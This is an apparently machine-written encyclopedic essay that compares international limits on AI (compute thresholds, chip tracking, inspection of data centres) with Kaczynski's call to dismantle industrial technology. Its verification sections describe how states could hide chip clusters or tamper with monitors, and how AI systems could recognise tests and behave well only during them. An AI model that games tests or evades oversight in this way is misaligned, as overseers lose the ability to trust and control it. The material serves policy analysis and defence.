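# Limiting AI within industrial society, compared with dismantling the technological system

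## The two proposals and where they come from

Limiting artificial intelligence (AI) and dismantling the technological system are rival responses to the dangers that many people see in advanced AI. Those who favour limits want governments to cap, slow or ban the development of the most capable AI while factories, power grids, hospitals and ordinary computers carry on as before. Those who favour dismantling argue that no such limit can last, because AI grows out of modern technology as a whole, and that people must therefore end large-scale industry. The debate goes back to nineteenth-century arguments over machinery. It became a practical one in 2025, when researchers published a draft treaty against the most advanced AI.

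*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects uncontrolled AI to end in human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans building any AI model with more than a set amount of computation. Current AI applications would stay in use. A sceptic could accept everything the paper says about the danger and still expect the treaty to fail, because chips get cheaper, methods improve, some government cheats, and firms still want AI after the signing. If so, the sceptic concludes, AI will stop only when the system that produces it ends. Theodore Kaczynski, an American mathematician who murdered three people, made the best-known general version of this argument thirty years earlier.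 In *Industrial Society and Its Future* (1995), a manifesto that he signed "FC", he denied that anyone could reform the system and called for a revolution against its economic and technological basis.

### What each side asks for

An industrial society depends on machine production, large power networks and long supply chains for its food, energy, health and goods. Limiting AI leaves such a society in place, and most versions of the proposal leave existing AI in place too.

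Dismantling means deliberately ending large-scale industrial technology as a whole, including AI. The French thinker Jacques Ellul, and Kaczynski after him, treated interdependent modern technologies and the organisations that run them as a single technological system, which is what would be dismantled. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen 2019), Kaczynski would have kept tools that a small community can use without outside help, such as water wheels and the products of a smithy. He expected that most people would feed themselves as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters. A collapse through war or plague would not count as dismantling, since nobody would have chosen it for this purpose, and neither would one household's retreat to the woods. The word does not imply violence. Kaczynski killed for his cause, but his manifesto leaves open whether the revolution would need force, and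 Moen notes that David Skrbina, the academic philosopher most sympathetic to him, does not endorse his calls for violence.

### Three senses of "feasible"

Each camp accuses the other of proposing the impossible, which can mean several things. A proposal is technically possible if the means exist to carry it out, assuming the people in charge want to. It is politically attainable if enough governments, firms and voters could come to want it. A proposal that meets both conditions may still not last. A rule may work when it is signed and fail ten years later, when methods have advanced and somebody has found a way to profit from breaking it.

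Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if states put it into effect today, but they concede that the political will does not yet exist. They also warn that advances in AI could weaken the treaty later. Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed limit on computation would allow increasingly capable models over time.

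People often mistake arguments about one sense for arguments about another. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quotes and disputes this line in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei's reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that he thinks developers can build it safely. The first reason concerns rivalry, and so whether a halt could win agreement and last. The other two concern whether a halt is worth having. None of them shows that a halt is technically impossible, and in the same sentence Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that safe AI is impossible.

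Dismantling has to pass the same three tests. Its advocates usually concede that it would be hard to bring about, but claim that its great merit is that it would last. Kaczynski thought that a revolution that destroyed advanced tools would be irreversible, whereas the socialist revolutions of the twentieth century had changed only the structure of society.

### The vocabulary of AI, and where AI stands in late 2026

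Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Developers train such a model with an automated process that repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that these models have hundreds of billions to trillions of weights. No engineer sets the weights by hand, and nobody can reliably tell from them why a model made a particular choice. Running the finished model, to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Lawmakers can regulate training and inference separately, so a state can forbid new training above some size and still allow inference on every existing model. Advocates of limits can therefore promise to halt the advance of AI while keeping existing models in use.

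Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. A compute threshold is a legal ceiling on that total. The draft treaty sets its ceiling at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, a trillion trillion operations. According to the drafters' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about five times, so the ceiling is below what was used to train models that anyone can already download. The ceiling is meant to prevent superintelligence, AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks.

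By their developers' accounts, the leading AI systems of late 2026 already do original technical work with little supervision. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026), Anthropic reported in October that its model Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient circuits for quantum computers across eight computational tasks. The model proposed a design, received a score from an automated evaluator and tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of its circuits beat published ones by a factor of ten or more. On 30 November the company added that unreleased models had helped to develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the basis of two major encryption standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dates a sharp acceleration to roughly the summer of 2026. Each of these results is in a single field, whereas the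 definition of superintelligence covers every cognitive task. Many advocates of limits are worried about something narrower and more immediate, which is that AI has begun to contribute to the research that produces its successors.

### From the Luddites to Kaczynski

The original Luddites, English textile workers active between 1811 and 1817, fought over certain machines and the terms on which employers used them. They had no programme for ending industry, though "Luddite" now means anyone who dislikes technology. *We should all be Luddites* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, corrects this confusion, although it is advocacy and its portrait is flattering. It presents the Luddites as skilled craftsmen who smashed weaving machines because a few owners, backed by the state, were using the machines to take control of their livelihoods. The Luddites were closer to people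 who now want to regulate AI than to Kaczynski, who wanted the looms, the factories and the power supply all gone.

The English writer Samuel Butler proposed destroying all machines in a letter to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. He argued that machines were evolving faster than living things, that humans would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that the machines should be destroyed while there was time. He returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country where a learned book has persuaded people to destroy every machine invented in the preceding 271 years. They chose that cut-off after a long dispute over whether to spare a mangle much used by washerwomen. *Erewhon* is a satire, and it is hard to say how much of this Butler meant, but the dispute over the mangle illustrates a real difficulty, since anyone who wants to remove dangerous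 machines has to decide which ones are dangerous.

Ellul gave the idea a theory in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. Its subject is what he called technique, by which he meant all the mechanical and organisational methods that aim at maximum efficiency. A personnel department belongs to it as much as an assembly line does. Ellul thought that technique had a momentum that overrides human concerns, but his book contains no plan for a revolt. Kaczynski took much of his picture of technology from it. Other readers of the same tradition proposed much less than he did. Chellis Glendinning's 1990 *Notes towards a Neo-Luddite manifesto*, for example, proposed dismantling chemical, nuclear and electromagnetic technologies, along with genetic engineering, and looking for new technologies of local scale. This goes far beyond limiting AI, though it stops somewhat short of ending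 all industrial technology.

Kaczynski was an assistant professor of mathematics at Berkeley before he moved to a cabin in Montana. Moen records that he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. *The Washington Post* printed his manifesto on 19 September 1995, after he had threatened to kill again unless that paper or *The New York Times* published it. The FBI had recommended publication, hoping to identify the writer, and his family recognised the style.

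Paragraphs 171 to 178 consider what happens if industrial society overcomes its present troubles. Kaczynski first supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than human beings, which is close to the current definition of superintelligence. He sees two possible outcomes. In one, the machines make their own decisions. He expects people to hand over one decision after another because the machines' decisions work out better, until the system is too complex for any human to run. He doesn't expect the machines to seize power or people to surrender it deliberately. By then, he writes, turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

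In the other scenario, humans keep control, but only a tiny elite controls the large systems. Nobody needs the majority's labour any longer. A ruthless elite might kill the majority. A humane one might use propaganda or biological means to lower the birth rate until the majority dies out. An elite of kindly liberals would keep everyone fed, healthy and busy with hobbies, and would give treatment to anyone who became discontented. Kaczynski thought people might well be happy under this last arrangement, but compared their status to that of domestic animals.

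Paragraph 175 is less famous but matters more for the comparison with limits. In it, Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists fail to produce AI, yet he still foresees a growing surplus of people unable to find work, and ever greater demands for training, specialisation and docility on those who are employed. His conclusion that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system" therefore does not depend on AI. Even a cap on AI that held indefinitely would not address his complaint about lost freedom and dignity. Someone who mainly fears extinction through AI, by contrast, has a reason to support dismantling the system only if the cap cannot hold, so for that reader the case depends entirely on the three senses of feasibility.

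The passage has a mixed record as a forecast. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of new technology, noted after Kaczynski's death in 2023 that more people had jobs than at any time in history, 28 years after he described a rising surplus of workers. This is evidence against paragraph 175, but it has little bearing on the two AI scenarios, which concern machines that nobody had built by then. The newsletter opposes both limits and dismantling, concluding that technological stasis is almost never the answer and that heavy regulation of AI would make rule by a small elite more likely.

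### From Joy's essay to the call for a ban

The modern case for limits has an odd link to the same pages. In 1998 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, read the passage with the two scenarios about intelligent machines in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It troubled him, and when he turned the page he learned that Kaczynski had written it. Joy (2000) quotes the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us*. He calls the bombings murderous and criminally insane, and mentions that one of them gravely injured his friend, the computer scientist David Gelernter, but he admits to seeing some merit in the reasoning.

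Joy instead focused on three fields, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, whose products might copy themselves. A bomb goes off once, but a self-replicating machine or organism can become many, and a small group might be able to make one with knowledge alone, without a large plant or rare materials. He judged defensive shields to be as dangerous as the technologies they would guard against. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 treaty on biological weapons and the 1993 treaty on chemical weapons extended.

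Joy and Kaczynski disagree less about intelligent machines than about the technology that came before them. The manifesto opens by calling the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race, while Joy holds that it has immeasurably improved everyone's life over two centuries. Someone who agrees with Joy about that can fully share Kaczynski's fear of intelligent machines and still have no reason to want the power stations shut. The choice of remedy also depends on how much one values the rest of technology and on whether the dangerous part can be separated from it.

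On that second point, Joy acknowledged a weakness in his proposal. He wrote that checking whether a country has given something up is as hard as telling the forbidden activity from the legitimate one. Nuclear technology had separated fairly well into military and commercial uses, but his three fields had not. Verification, the means by which one state checks that another is keeping an agreement, would therefore have to reach into private companies on an unprecedented scale. Joy also drew immediate criticism from the side opposite Kaczynski's. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which appeared the month after Joy's essay, argued that his ideas about relinquishment were unrealistic and ignored earlier work on future technologies.

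Joy had proposed a principle but no definite limit. The first widely signed demand for a definite limit on AI was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published on 22 March and that has drawn more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, with a government moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. They also said they were not asking for a pause on AI in general. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the institute's staff repeated that they were not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

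The same organisation went further on 22 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only once scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. The statement has no end date and no reference model, so the limit applies to a capability that nobody has yet measured, which makes it easier to sign and harder to enforce than the 2023 letter. The signatories are an unusual mix. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) highlighted the prince, the AI pioneer Hinton and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to President Trump, and the institute counts eight Nobel laureates. The statement's own site shows 71,390 signatures, while the institute's main site gives 134,015 for the same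 text. The campaign is not hostile to technology, as the organisers predict in their press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, that AI tools could help human beings flourish.

### Who holds each view now

Proposals to limit AI have reached national politics. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders and other American lawmakers had unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. On the same day, the campaigner Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for another warning shot. In a Senate speech on 2 December, Sanders demanded a pause on advanced AI as well as the ban, according to Mint's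 *Bernie Sanders Declares AI A National Emergency On U.S. Senate Floor* (2026).

People who favour limits disagree about how strict they should be and how long they should last. The 2023 letter asked for six months. Scher and colleagues envisage decades, until researchers know how to make superintelligence safe, while the Sanders bill has no such condition. Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that they are serious, then negotiate an international slowdown, and resume slowly only if China is set on racing regardless. Company leaders ask for less. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI, and he wants to slow the pace without stopping. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI propose limits on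 how far superintelligent systems may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards before each new threshold, as Business Standard reported. Their plan assumes that superintelligence will be built and limits how capable it can become, which makes it a very different policy from the one in the 2025 statement.

Dismantling has far fewer public defenders. Kaczynski developed his case from prison, mainly in *Anti-Tech Revolution* (2016). A movement named after the book formed in Europe in 2022 and aims to return to pre-industrial technology. Skrbina corresponded with Kaczynski for years, published alongside him and called him "a revolutionary for our time". Moen rejects Kaczynski's theory as a whole because it depends on ethical premises that Kaczynski never defends, but he thinks several of Kaczynski's worries about technological development deserve serious attention. He points out that Nick Bostrom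 and Julian Savulescu, both prominent defenders of using technology to enhance human beings, have raised some of the same worries.

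## How AI could be limited while industry continues

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which the rest of industry can mostly do without. Advocates of limits on AI think this requirement, which Joy's three fields lacked, would make forbidden work easier to detect.

### Why chips are the point of control

An AI chip is a processor designed for the multiplications that make up most of the work of training and running a model. Such chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues. Barnett (2026) estimates in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 such chips. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost between $300 million and $3 billion.

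Developers also need algorithms, data and electricity. Anyone can easily copy algorithms and data, and a government that rationed electricity to stop AI would also restrict everything else that runs on it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme for checking compliance on chips because those other resources have broader uses.

Very few firms make AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the production process that most AI chips require. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Some of the same processes make smartphone chips, but Scher and colleagues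 think inspectors could easily tell the two apart, because current AI chips have far more high-bandwidth memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices. They acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, so production may become less concentrated.

Controlling chips works best before a dangerous model exists. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and the weights of the largest open models, at about one terabyte, fit on an ordinary hard drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy of a model has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent the training of dangerous models, since afterwards they would have to watch every small cluster of chips that could run one.

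### Limits on scale, pace, research and use

Proposals to limit AI differ in what they restrict. A limit on scale caps the computation used to train one model. A limit on pace slows AI's progress, for example by capping the number of new chips each year or requiring approval before each larger training run. A limit on research forbids work on methods that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. A limit on use applies to finished models. For example, an operator might have to block requests for help with biological weapons but could still answer all other requests.

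Inspectors need different evidence to enforce each kind of limit on AI. To enforce a cap on scale, they have to measure computation at large sites. To enforce a research ban, they have to know what several thousand specialists are working on. To enforce rules on use, they have to monitor inference, which can run on much smaller machines.

Barnett argues that even a modest slowdown would not avoid these problems, because a government that wants to slow or steer AI has to monitor how its chips are used, just as it would to enforce a complete halt. A country that slows down alone also risks falling behind its rivals, so it will want to monitor them too. He makes an exception for governments that will accept much weaker assurance and rely on lawsuits or on companies' own safety reports.

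### The draft agreement, step by step

The most detailed design for a halt is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. It combines limits on scale and research with close supervision of chips.

**Training.** The draft caps training runs at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and sets a second threshold at 10<sup>22</sup>. For a run between the two, a developer must first hand over its code, grant access to its data and estimate the size of the run. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Runs below 10<sup>22</sup> need no approval. The draft uses computation as a proxy for a model's abilities because nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training.

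The 50 to 100 models that had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025 could stay in use, but the draft caps further training of any existing model at 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

**Existing chips.** Any group of chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s may operate only at a site that its government has declared and opened to monitoring. Governments have 120 days to find all such groups and submit a register of them. Large data centres stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups may have to move their chips to a larger site and connect to them remotely. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, because someone could otherwise report it as scrap and then repair it.

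**New chips.** Inspectors monitor each AI chip from the factory until it is installed at a declared site. A plant that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips. The governing council may also cap yearly production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the agreement.

To check what the chips are doing, inspectors may use cameras, measure power and heat, study network traffic and rerun jobs that an operator has declared. They can also make use of the fact that, with the methods of 2025, chips exchange far more data during training than during inference. A data centre wired with slow cables can therefore answer users' questions but cannot train a large model. If no method gives enough assurance, operators must switch the chips off.

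**Research.** The draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, let training run across scattered sites, or produce better AI chips. Without these restrictions, better algorithms would gradually make the compute ceiling ineffective. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview them and keep track of where they work.

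**Government.** The United States and China form the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus. Each can veto the decisions of a technical body that runs the system. The head of that body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. If a state persists in building superintelligence, members begin with measures such as sanctions and may use cyber operations or military force as a last resort. A country may leave after a year's notice, but it must first give up its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable.

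### What sixteen chips can do

The limit of sixteen chips makes sense only alongside the limits on training. Chips rarely work at full speed, and 50 per cent utilisation is a realistic if optimistic figure. At that utilisation, sixteen chips each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second perform 8 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in total. The owner of sixteen unmonitored chips could therefore reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations, where the monitored range begins, in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks. Reaching the ban at 10<sup>24</sup> would take a hundred times as long, or about four years.

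The drafters give times half as long, 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips use a less precise number format that doubles their speed. The table below uses the slower speed. Its last column gives the drafters' judgement of how hard it would be to find a cluster of each size.

| H100-class chips | Time to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | Time to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Difficulty of finding them |
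|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 weeks | 4 years | Likely to be challenging |
| 100 | 2.3 days | 7.6 months | Becoming difficult |
| 1,000 | 5.6 hours | 23 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 33 minutes | 2.3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 3 minutes | 5.6 hours | Easy |

The hardest case for the draft is a cluster of about a thousand chips. Someone could use it to break the ban in just over three weeks, and the drafters are not sure that anyone would find it. The treaty text allows 120 days to gather every cluster above the limit, but the drafters expect in an appendix that gathering the smallest ones will take until the second year.

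Small clusters could also work together. Sixteen groups of sixteen chips, worth about $8 million at 2025 prices, would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in three months if the links between them caused no delay. The draft treats chips that share a job as one cluster, so this would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover the connection. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, lowering the limit below sixteen chips, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic. He concedes that a lower limit would make monitoring more intrusive and that a competent state might disguise the traffic.

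### Less drastic designs

Other proposals would intrude less or could start sooner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) summarises several of them. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2024) would require developers above certain compute thresholds to obtain a licence and justify the safety of their systems in advance. It would also forbid particular abilities, such as self-improvement, and aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025) would limit computation through controls built into chips and make developers more heavily liable for systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence.

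Governments could also require AI companies to accept embedded auditors, whom Barnett and colleagues compare to the compliance monitors who work inside financial firms. These auditors could learn about a dangerous model long before its release, and one government could impose the rule without a treaty. But auditors at a known company would not find a secret project elsewhere, so they would do little to reassure a foreign rival.

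A moratorium on making new AI chips would be easier to verify than any of these. Rival states could use satellite images and electricity use to check that a plant had shut down, without learning anything about the software its customers run. The moratorium would harm chip makers but leave existing chips in service, so it would be more useful the earlier it began. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

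In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose that governments build an "Off Switch" now and decide later whether to use it. This would give them the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand. Barnett and Scher compare the Off Switch, followed by an eventual halt, with three alternatives: an American national project to build advanced AI first, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low only for the Off Switch. These ratings are their own judgements, and both advocate a halt. They also acknowledge that this approach would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI, and would not be a complete strategy.

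Barnett lists steps governments could take today at little cost. Governments could find out where AI chips are and require new ones to report their location. They could encourage small customers to rent computing power over the internet instead of buying chips, which would keep the hardware in a few large sites. They could also stop chip-making equipment from spreading to countries unlikely to accept inspection, fund better monitoring devices, and make companies report dangerous capabilities. A politician who doubts the danger could still support these steps, since none of them stops AI.

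The main difficulty with waiting is that nobody knows when it will be too late. Barnett admits that there is no clear way to tell how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model would be the first that governments could not contain. An option to halt also protects people only if leaders use it in time. The draft similarly rejects a plan to wait and pause later, because a dangerous model would already exist if governments acted one training run too late.

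### How inspectors could check

Baker and colleagues, several of whom work at the American research organisation RAND, give the fullest account of how a state could prove that it is keeping an agreement. Their working paper draws on 18 expert interviews and has not been through formal peer review. They show that looking at a company's public products isn't enough, since a state could run a secret model elsewhere or have its systems recognise a test and behave well during it.

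Inspectors would have to establish that the models and outputs a developer declares came from the training and inference it describes, and that those models pass whatever tests the agreement sets. They would also have to establish that the declared jobs account for all the work done at known data centres, and that there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips under one owner's control.

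The proposal has six layers of evidence, half of them technical:

- Security features inside the chips could keep a trustworthy record of what each chip has run.
- Devices on the cables could copy the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared job.
- Sensors could measure power use and similar signals, to estimate how much work the chips have done.
- Whistleblower programmes could give staff a safe way to report violations.
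- Interviews with staff could expose inconsistent stories.
- National intelligence agencies could look for violations by their usual means.

Each layer is meant to verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Within a layer, however, a cheater can focus on whichever of the four facts is hardest to check. For example, even perfect monitoring of known data centres would not detect a hidden one.

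Suppose that a site with 1,000 chips runs at 50 per cent utilisation for thirty days and performs about 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The operator declares jobs that add up to 3 × 10<sup>23</sup>. Inspectors rerun a sample of these jobs on chips they trust and find that the descriptions are accurate. They then estimate the total work from the sensors' power readings and find that about 10<sup>24</sup> operations were undeclared, enough for a run at the treaty's ceiling.

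This is much harder on larger sites. A hundred thousand chips would perform about 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in the same month, so a one per cent error in the estimate would exceed the entire ceiling. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that sampling methods may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise, and they limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months would perform about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times what the draft allows. Even if all their methods worked, they would not be enough to enforce the draft. The draft also needs its slow cables, approved code and resident inspectors because they can stop a forbidden run without an exact total.

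Many of the technical layers do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but they expect that states could evade the chip-based and sensor-based layers until engineers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, though their value depends on how many people a secret project needs and how loyal those people are. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or protecting whistleblowers. They give monitoring through the chips themselves their lowest rating, meaning that it lacks even working prototypes. The draft cites an estimate of two to five years for developing versions that could withstand a capable state.

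### Objections to verification

**Hidden chips.** Critics can point to the drafters' own estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A thousand of these chips, 1% of the lower figure, would be enough to break the ban in 23 days. Barnett accepts that the absolute number of untracked chips is what matters, so even a small share of the world's total could be too many.

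He replies that most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which are hard to conceal. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the substations, transmission lines and waste heat. This argument is good for very large sites but weak for a cluster of a thousand chips, which draws less than one megawatt. Scher and colleagues consider satellites only somewhat useful at that size, and rely more on sales records, informers and physical inspections. A secret project would also need skilled researchers, and governments might notice if they disappeared from public work.

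A state can tamper with monitoring devices in a data centre it owns, and it may suspect that a rival has hidden a weakness in them. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the devices and analyse the results on jointly secured computers. They also want to strictly limit what the devices can record, because no government will accept inspections that expose its secrets or its companies' models. These goals are sensible, but nobody has yet tested such devices against a determined state.

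Armed forces and intelligence agencies will not want foreigners to see their large computers. Barnett answers this objection by citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear forces despite deep mistrust. According to Scher and colleagues, the two sides exchanged the locations of their strategic weapons, carried out hundreds of inspections in the first few years and shared almost all the data that their missiles transmitted during test flights.

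Hostile powers can agree to inspections, but checking chips is harder than counting missiles. A missile beyond the permitted number is itself a violation, whereas an AI chip is legal and only some of its uses are forbidden. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could wait outside a former missile factory and weigh the lorries that left. Inspectors outside a data centre would learn something from its power use and heat, but probably not whether it was training a new model or running an old one. The drafters acknowledge this, and say the precedents show that a measure can be carried out, not that it will succeed for AI.

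The draft also has a gap that would let either the United States or China block inspections of its own military sites. Members can request a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, and the host must then open it within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each inspection by consensus, and the two countries are its founding members. If one blocked an inspection, the other could still use satellites and spies, withdraw, or resort to force, but it could not require an inspection. Negotiators could fix this by denying a country a vote on inspections of its own territory, though it is unclear whether either government would sign on those terms.

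If monitoring fails, states could, as a last resort, switch off their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors can check this without trusting any software on the chips. A shutdown would not affect hidden chips, and it would end the AI services running on declared ones, which Barnett recognises would make restraint much more expensive. But hospitals, factories and power grids would continue to operate. If every monitoring device failed, states would have to choose between accepting more risk and giving up more AI well before anyone had to consider giving up industry.

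### What people would keep and lose

An ordinary person in a member country would keep a phone, a laptop, a games console and access to existing AI models. Self-driving cars could continue to improve, since the draft allows exceptions for them. The main loss would be the more capable models that companies would otherwise have released. Very few hobbyists would notice the sixteen-chip limit. The drafters concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and would need narrowing to clearly exclude harmless programs such as spellcheckers.

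Whether people could keep today's models is less certain than it was. The drafters allowed people to keep using existing models because, in August 2025, none seemed able to advance superintelligence substantially just by running. In 2026, Barnett still assumed that existing systems were below the danger threshold. The research results Anthropic reported late that year are one reason to doubt this. If negotiators concluded that a released model could do substantial AI research, they would have to monitor inference as well, including on clusters much smaller than a data centre.

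A hospital would keep its scanners, records, ordinary computers and existing diagnostic software. It could also adopt new AI tools made for medicine, because the draft encourages research on diagnosis and drug discovery and allows exceptions for medical technology, including some above the general ceiling. A hospital that owned a large AI cluster might have to move it to a monitored site, and one that wanted to train a sizeable model would need approval from foreign inspectors. Patients would lose any treatments that more powerful general-purpose AI might have helped to discover.

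Most factories would see little change. The draft leaves robotics for specific tasks and research on industrial automation unrestricted, and it lets members trade advanced chips with one another for purposes other than AI. The firms most affected would be those that make AI chips or run data centres. They would have to admit inspectors, report chip transfers two weeks in advance and possibly accept a cap on production. AI researchers would lose the most, because the draft forbids them to fund, publish or teach prohibited work.

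Countries that refused to join would fare much worse, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips and would need permission to sell them any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer process, including the processors in modern phones and computers. Hospitals and factories in those countries could have trouble replacing ordinary equipment. Members might face milder effects over time, because the draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI-relevant chips, and some of the same processes are used to make phone chips.

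## How much technology would have to go to stop AI

Because of the overlap between AI chips and phone chips, even a narrow limit on AI would affect other products. Kaczynski and Ellul thought that all of modern technology is connected in this way, and that nobody can remove one part and keep the rest. If they were right, a limit on AI would either fail or grow into dismantling the whole technological system.

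### The inseparability claim

The inseparability claim is that people cannot remove the harmful parts of modern technology and keep the useful ones. Kaczynski, writing as FC, supports it with the example of medicine. He argues that medical progress depends on progress in chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, and that advanced treatments need equipment only a rich and technologically progressive society can supply. He concludes that much medical progress is impossible without the whole technological system.

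He adds that medicine would cause trouble even if someone could separate it from the rest of the technological system. A cure for diabetes would let people with a genetic tendency to the disease have as many children as anyone else, and he expects the genes to spread until society resorts to eugenics or genetic engineering. The example is weak because the genes would take many generations to spread. More plausibly, he thought no code of ethics could keep genetic engineering to a minor role for long, because most people would see many of its uses as obviously good.

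Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, gives a fuller account of the "unicity" of technology. Building any technology requires others, including some that seem unrelated. Fast transport, for example, made large cities and mass consumption possible, and these created a need for new materials and forms of organisation, which changed transport in turn. Ellul infers that nobody can sort good technologies from bad ones or solve a technological problem in isolation. French planners could calculate that farmers should make up 15 per cent of the population, but moving the surplus farmers off the land created problems of housing, work and adjustment to city life. He also thought that once a society has put enough money, labour and organisation into a technological course, it cannot stop or go back.

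Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Modern technologies depend on one another.
2. AI serves most of the others, or soon will.
3. Therefore nobody can remove AI and keep the rest.

Some of AI's supporters agree with Kaczynski that a society cannot comfortably keep the technological system without AI, although he wants to dismantle the system and they want to keep AI. They doubt that anyone can favour technology in general and make a single exception for AI. In simple growth models, AI that can substitute for human labour raises economic growth tenfold or more, and would then account for nearly all new technology and most improvements in living standards. On this view, pausing AI today is like pausing electricity in 1880, because it would hold back most other technologies too.

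### Does the rest of industry need AI?

Dependence between technologies is usually one-way. A frontier model needs chips, and chips need power stations and chemical plants, but engineers built those stations and plants without frontier models. A government could therefore close its AI laboratories and still produce chemicals, but if it closed its chemical plants it would eventually lose AI too. Kaczynski lists the sciences that medicine draws on, but this doesn't show that those sciences would fail without medicine.

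Ellul's discussion of computers illustrates the same point, although he meant it to support the opposite conclusion. In the 1970s, he complained that input and output devices were more than a generation behind the computers themselves, and that more than half of all computers were unprofitable. He took this as a sign of technology's unity, because a new machine in one place created demands everywhere else. But the mismatch held back the computers, while telephones and factories kept working even if they were badly suited to computers.

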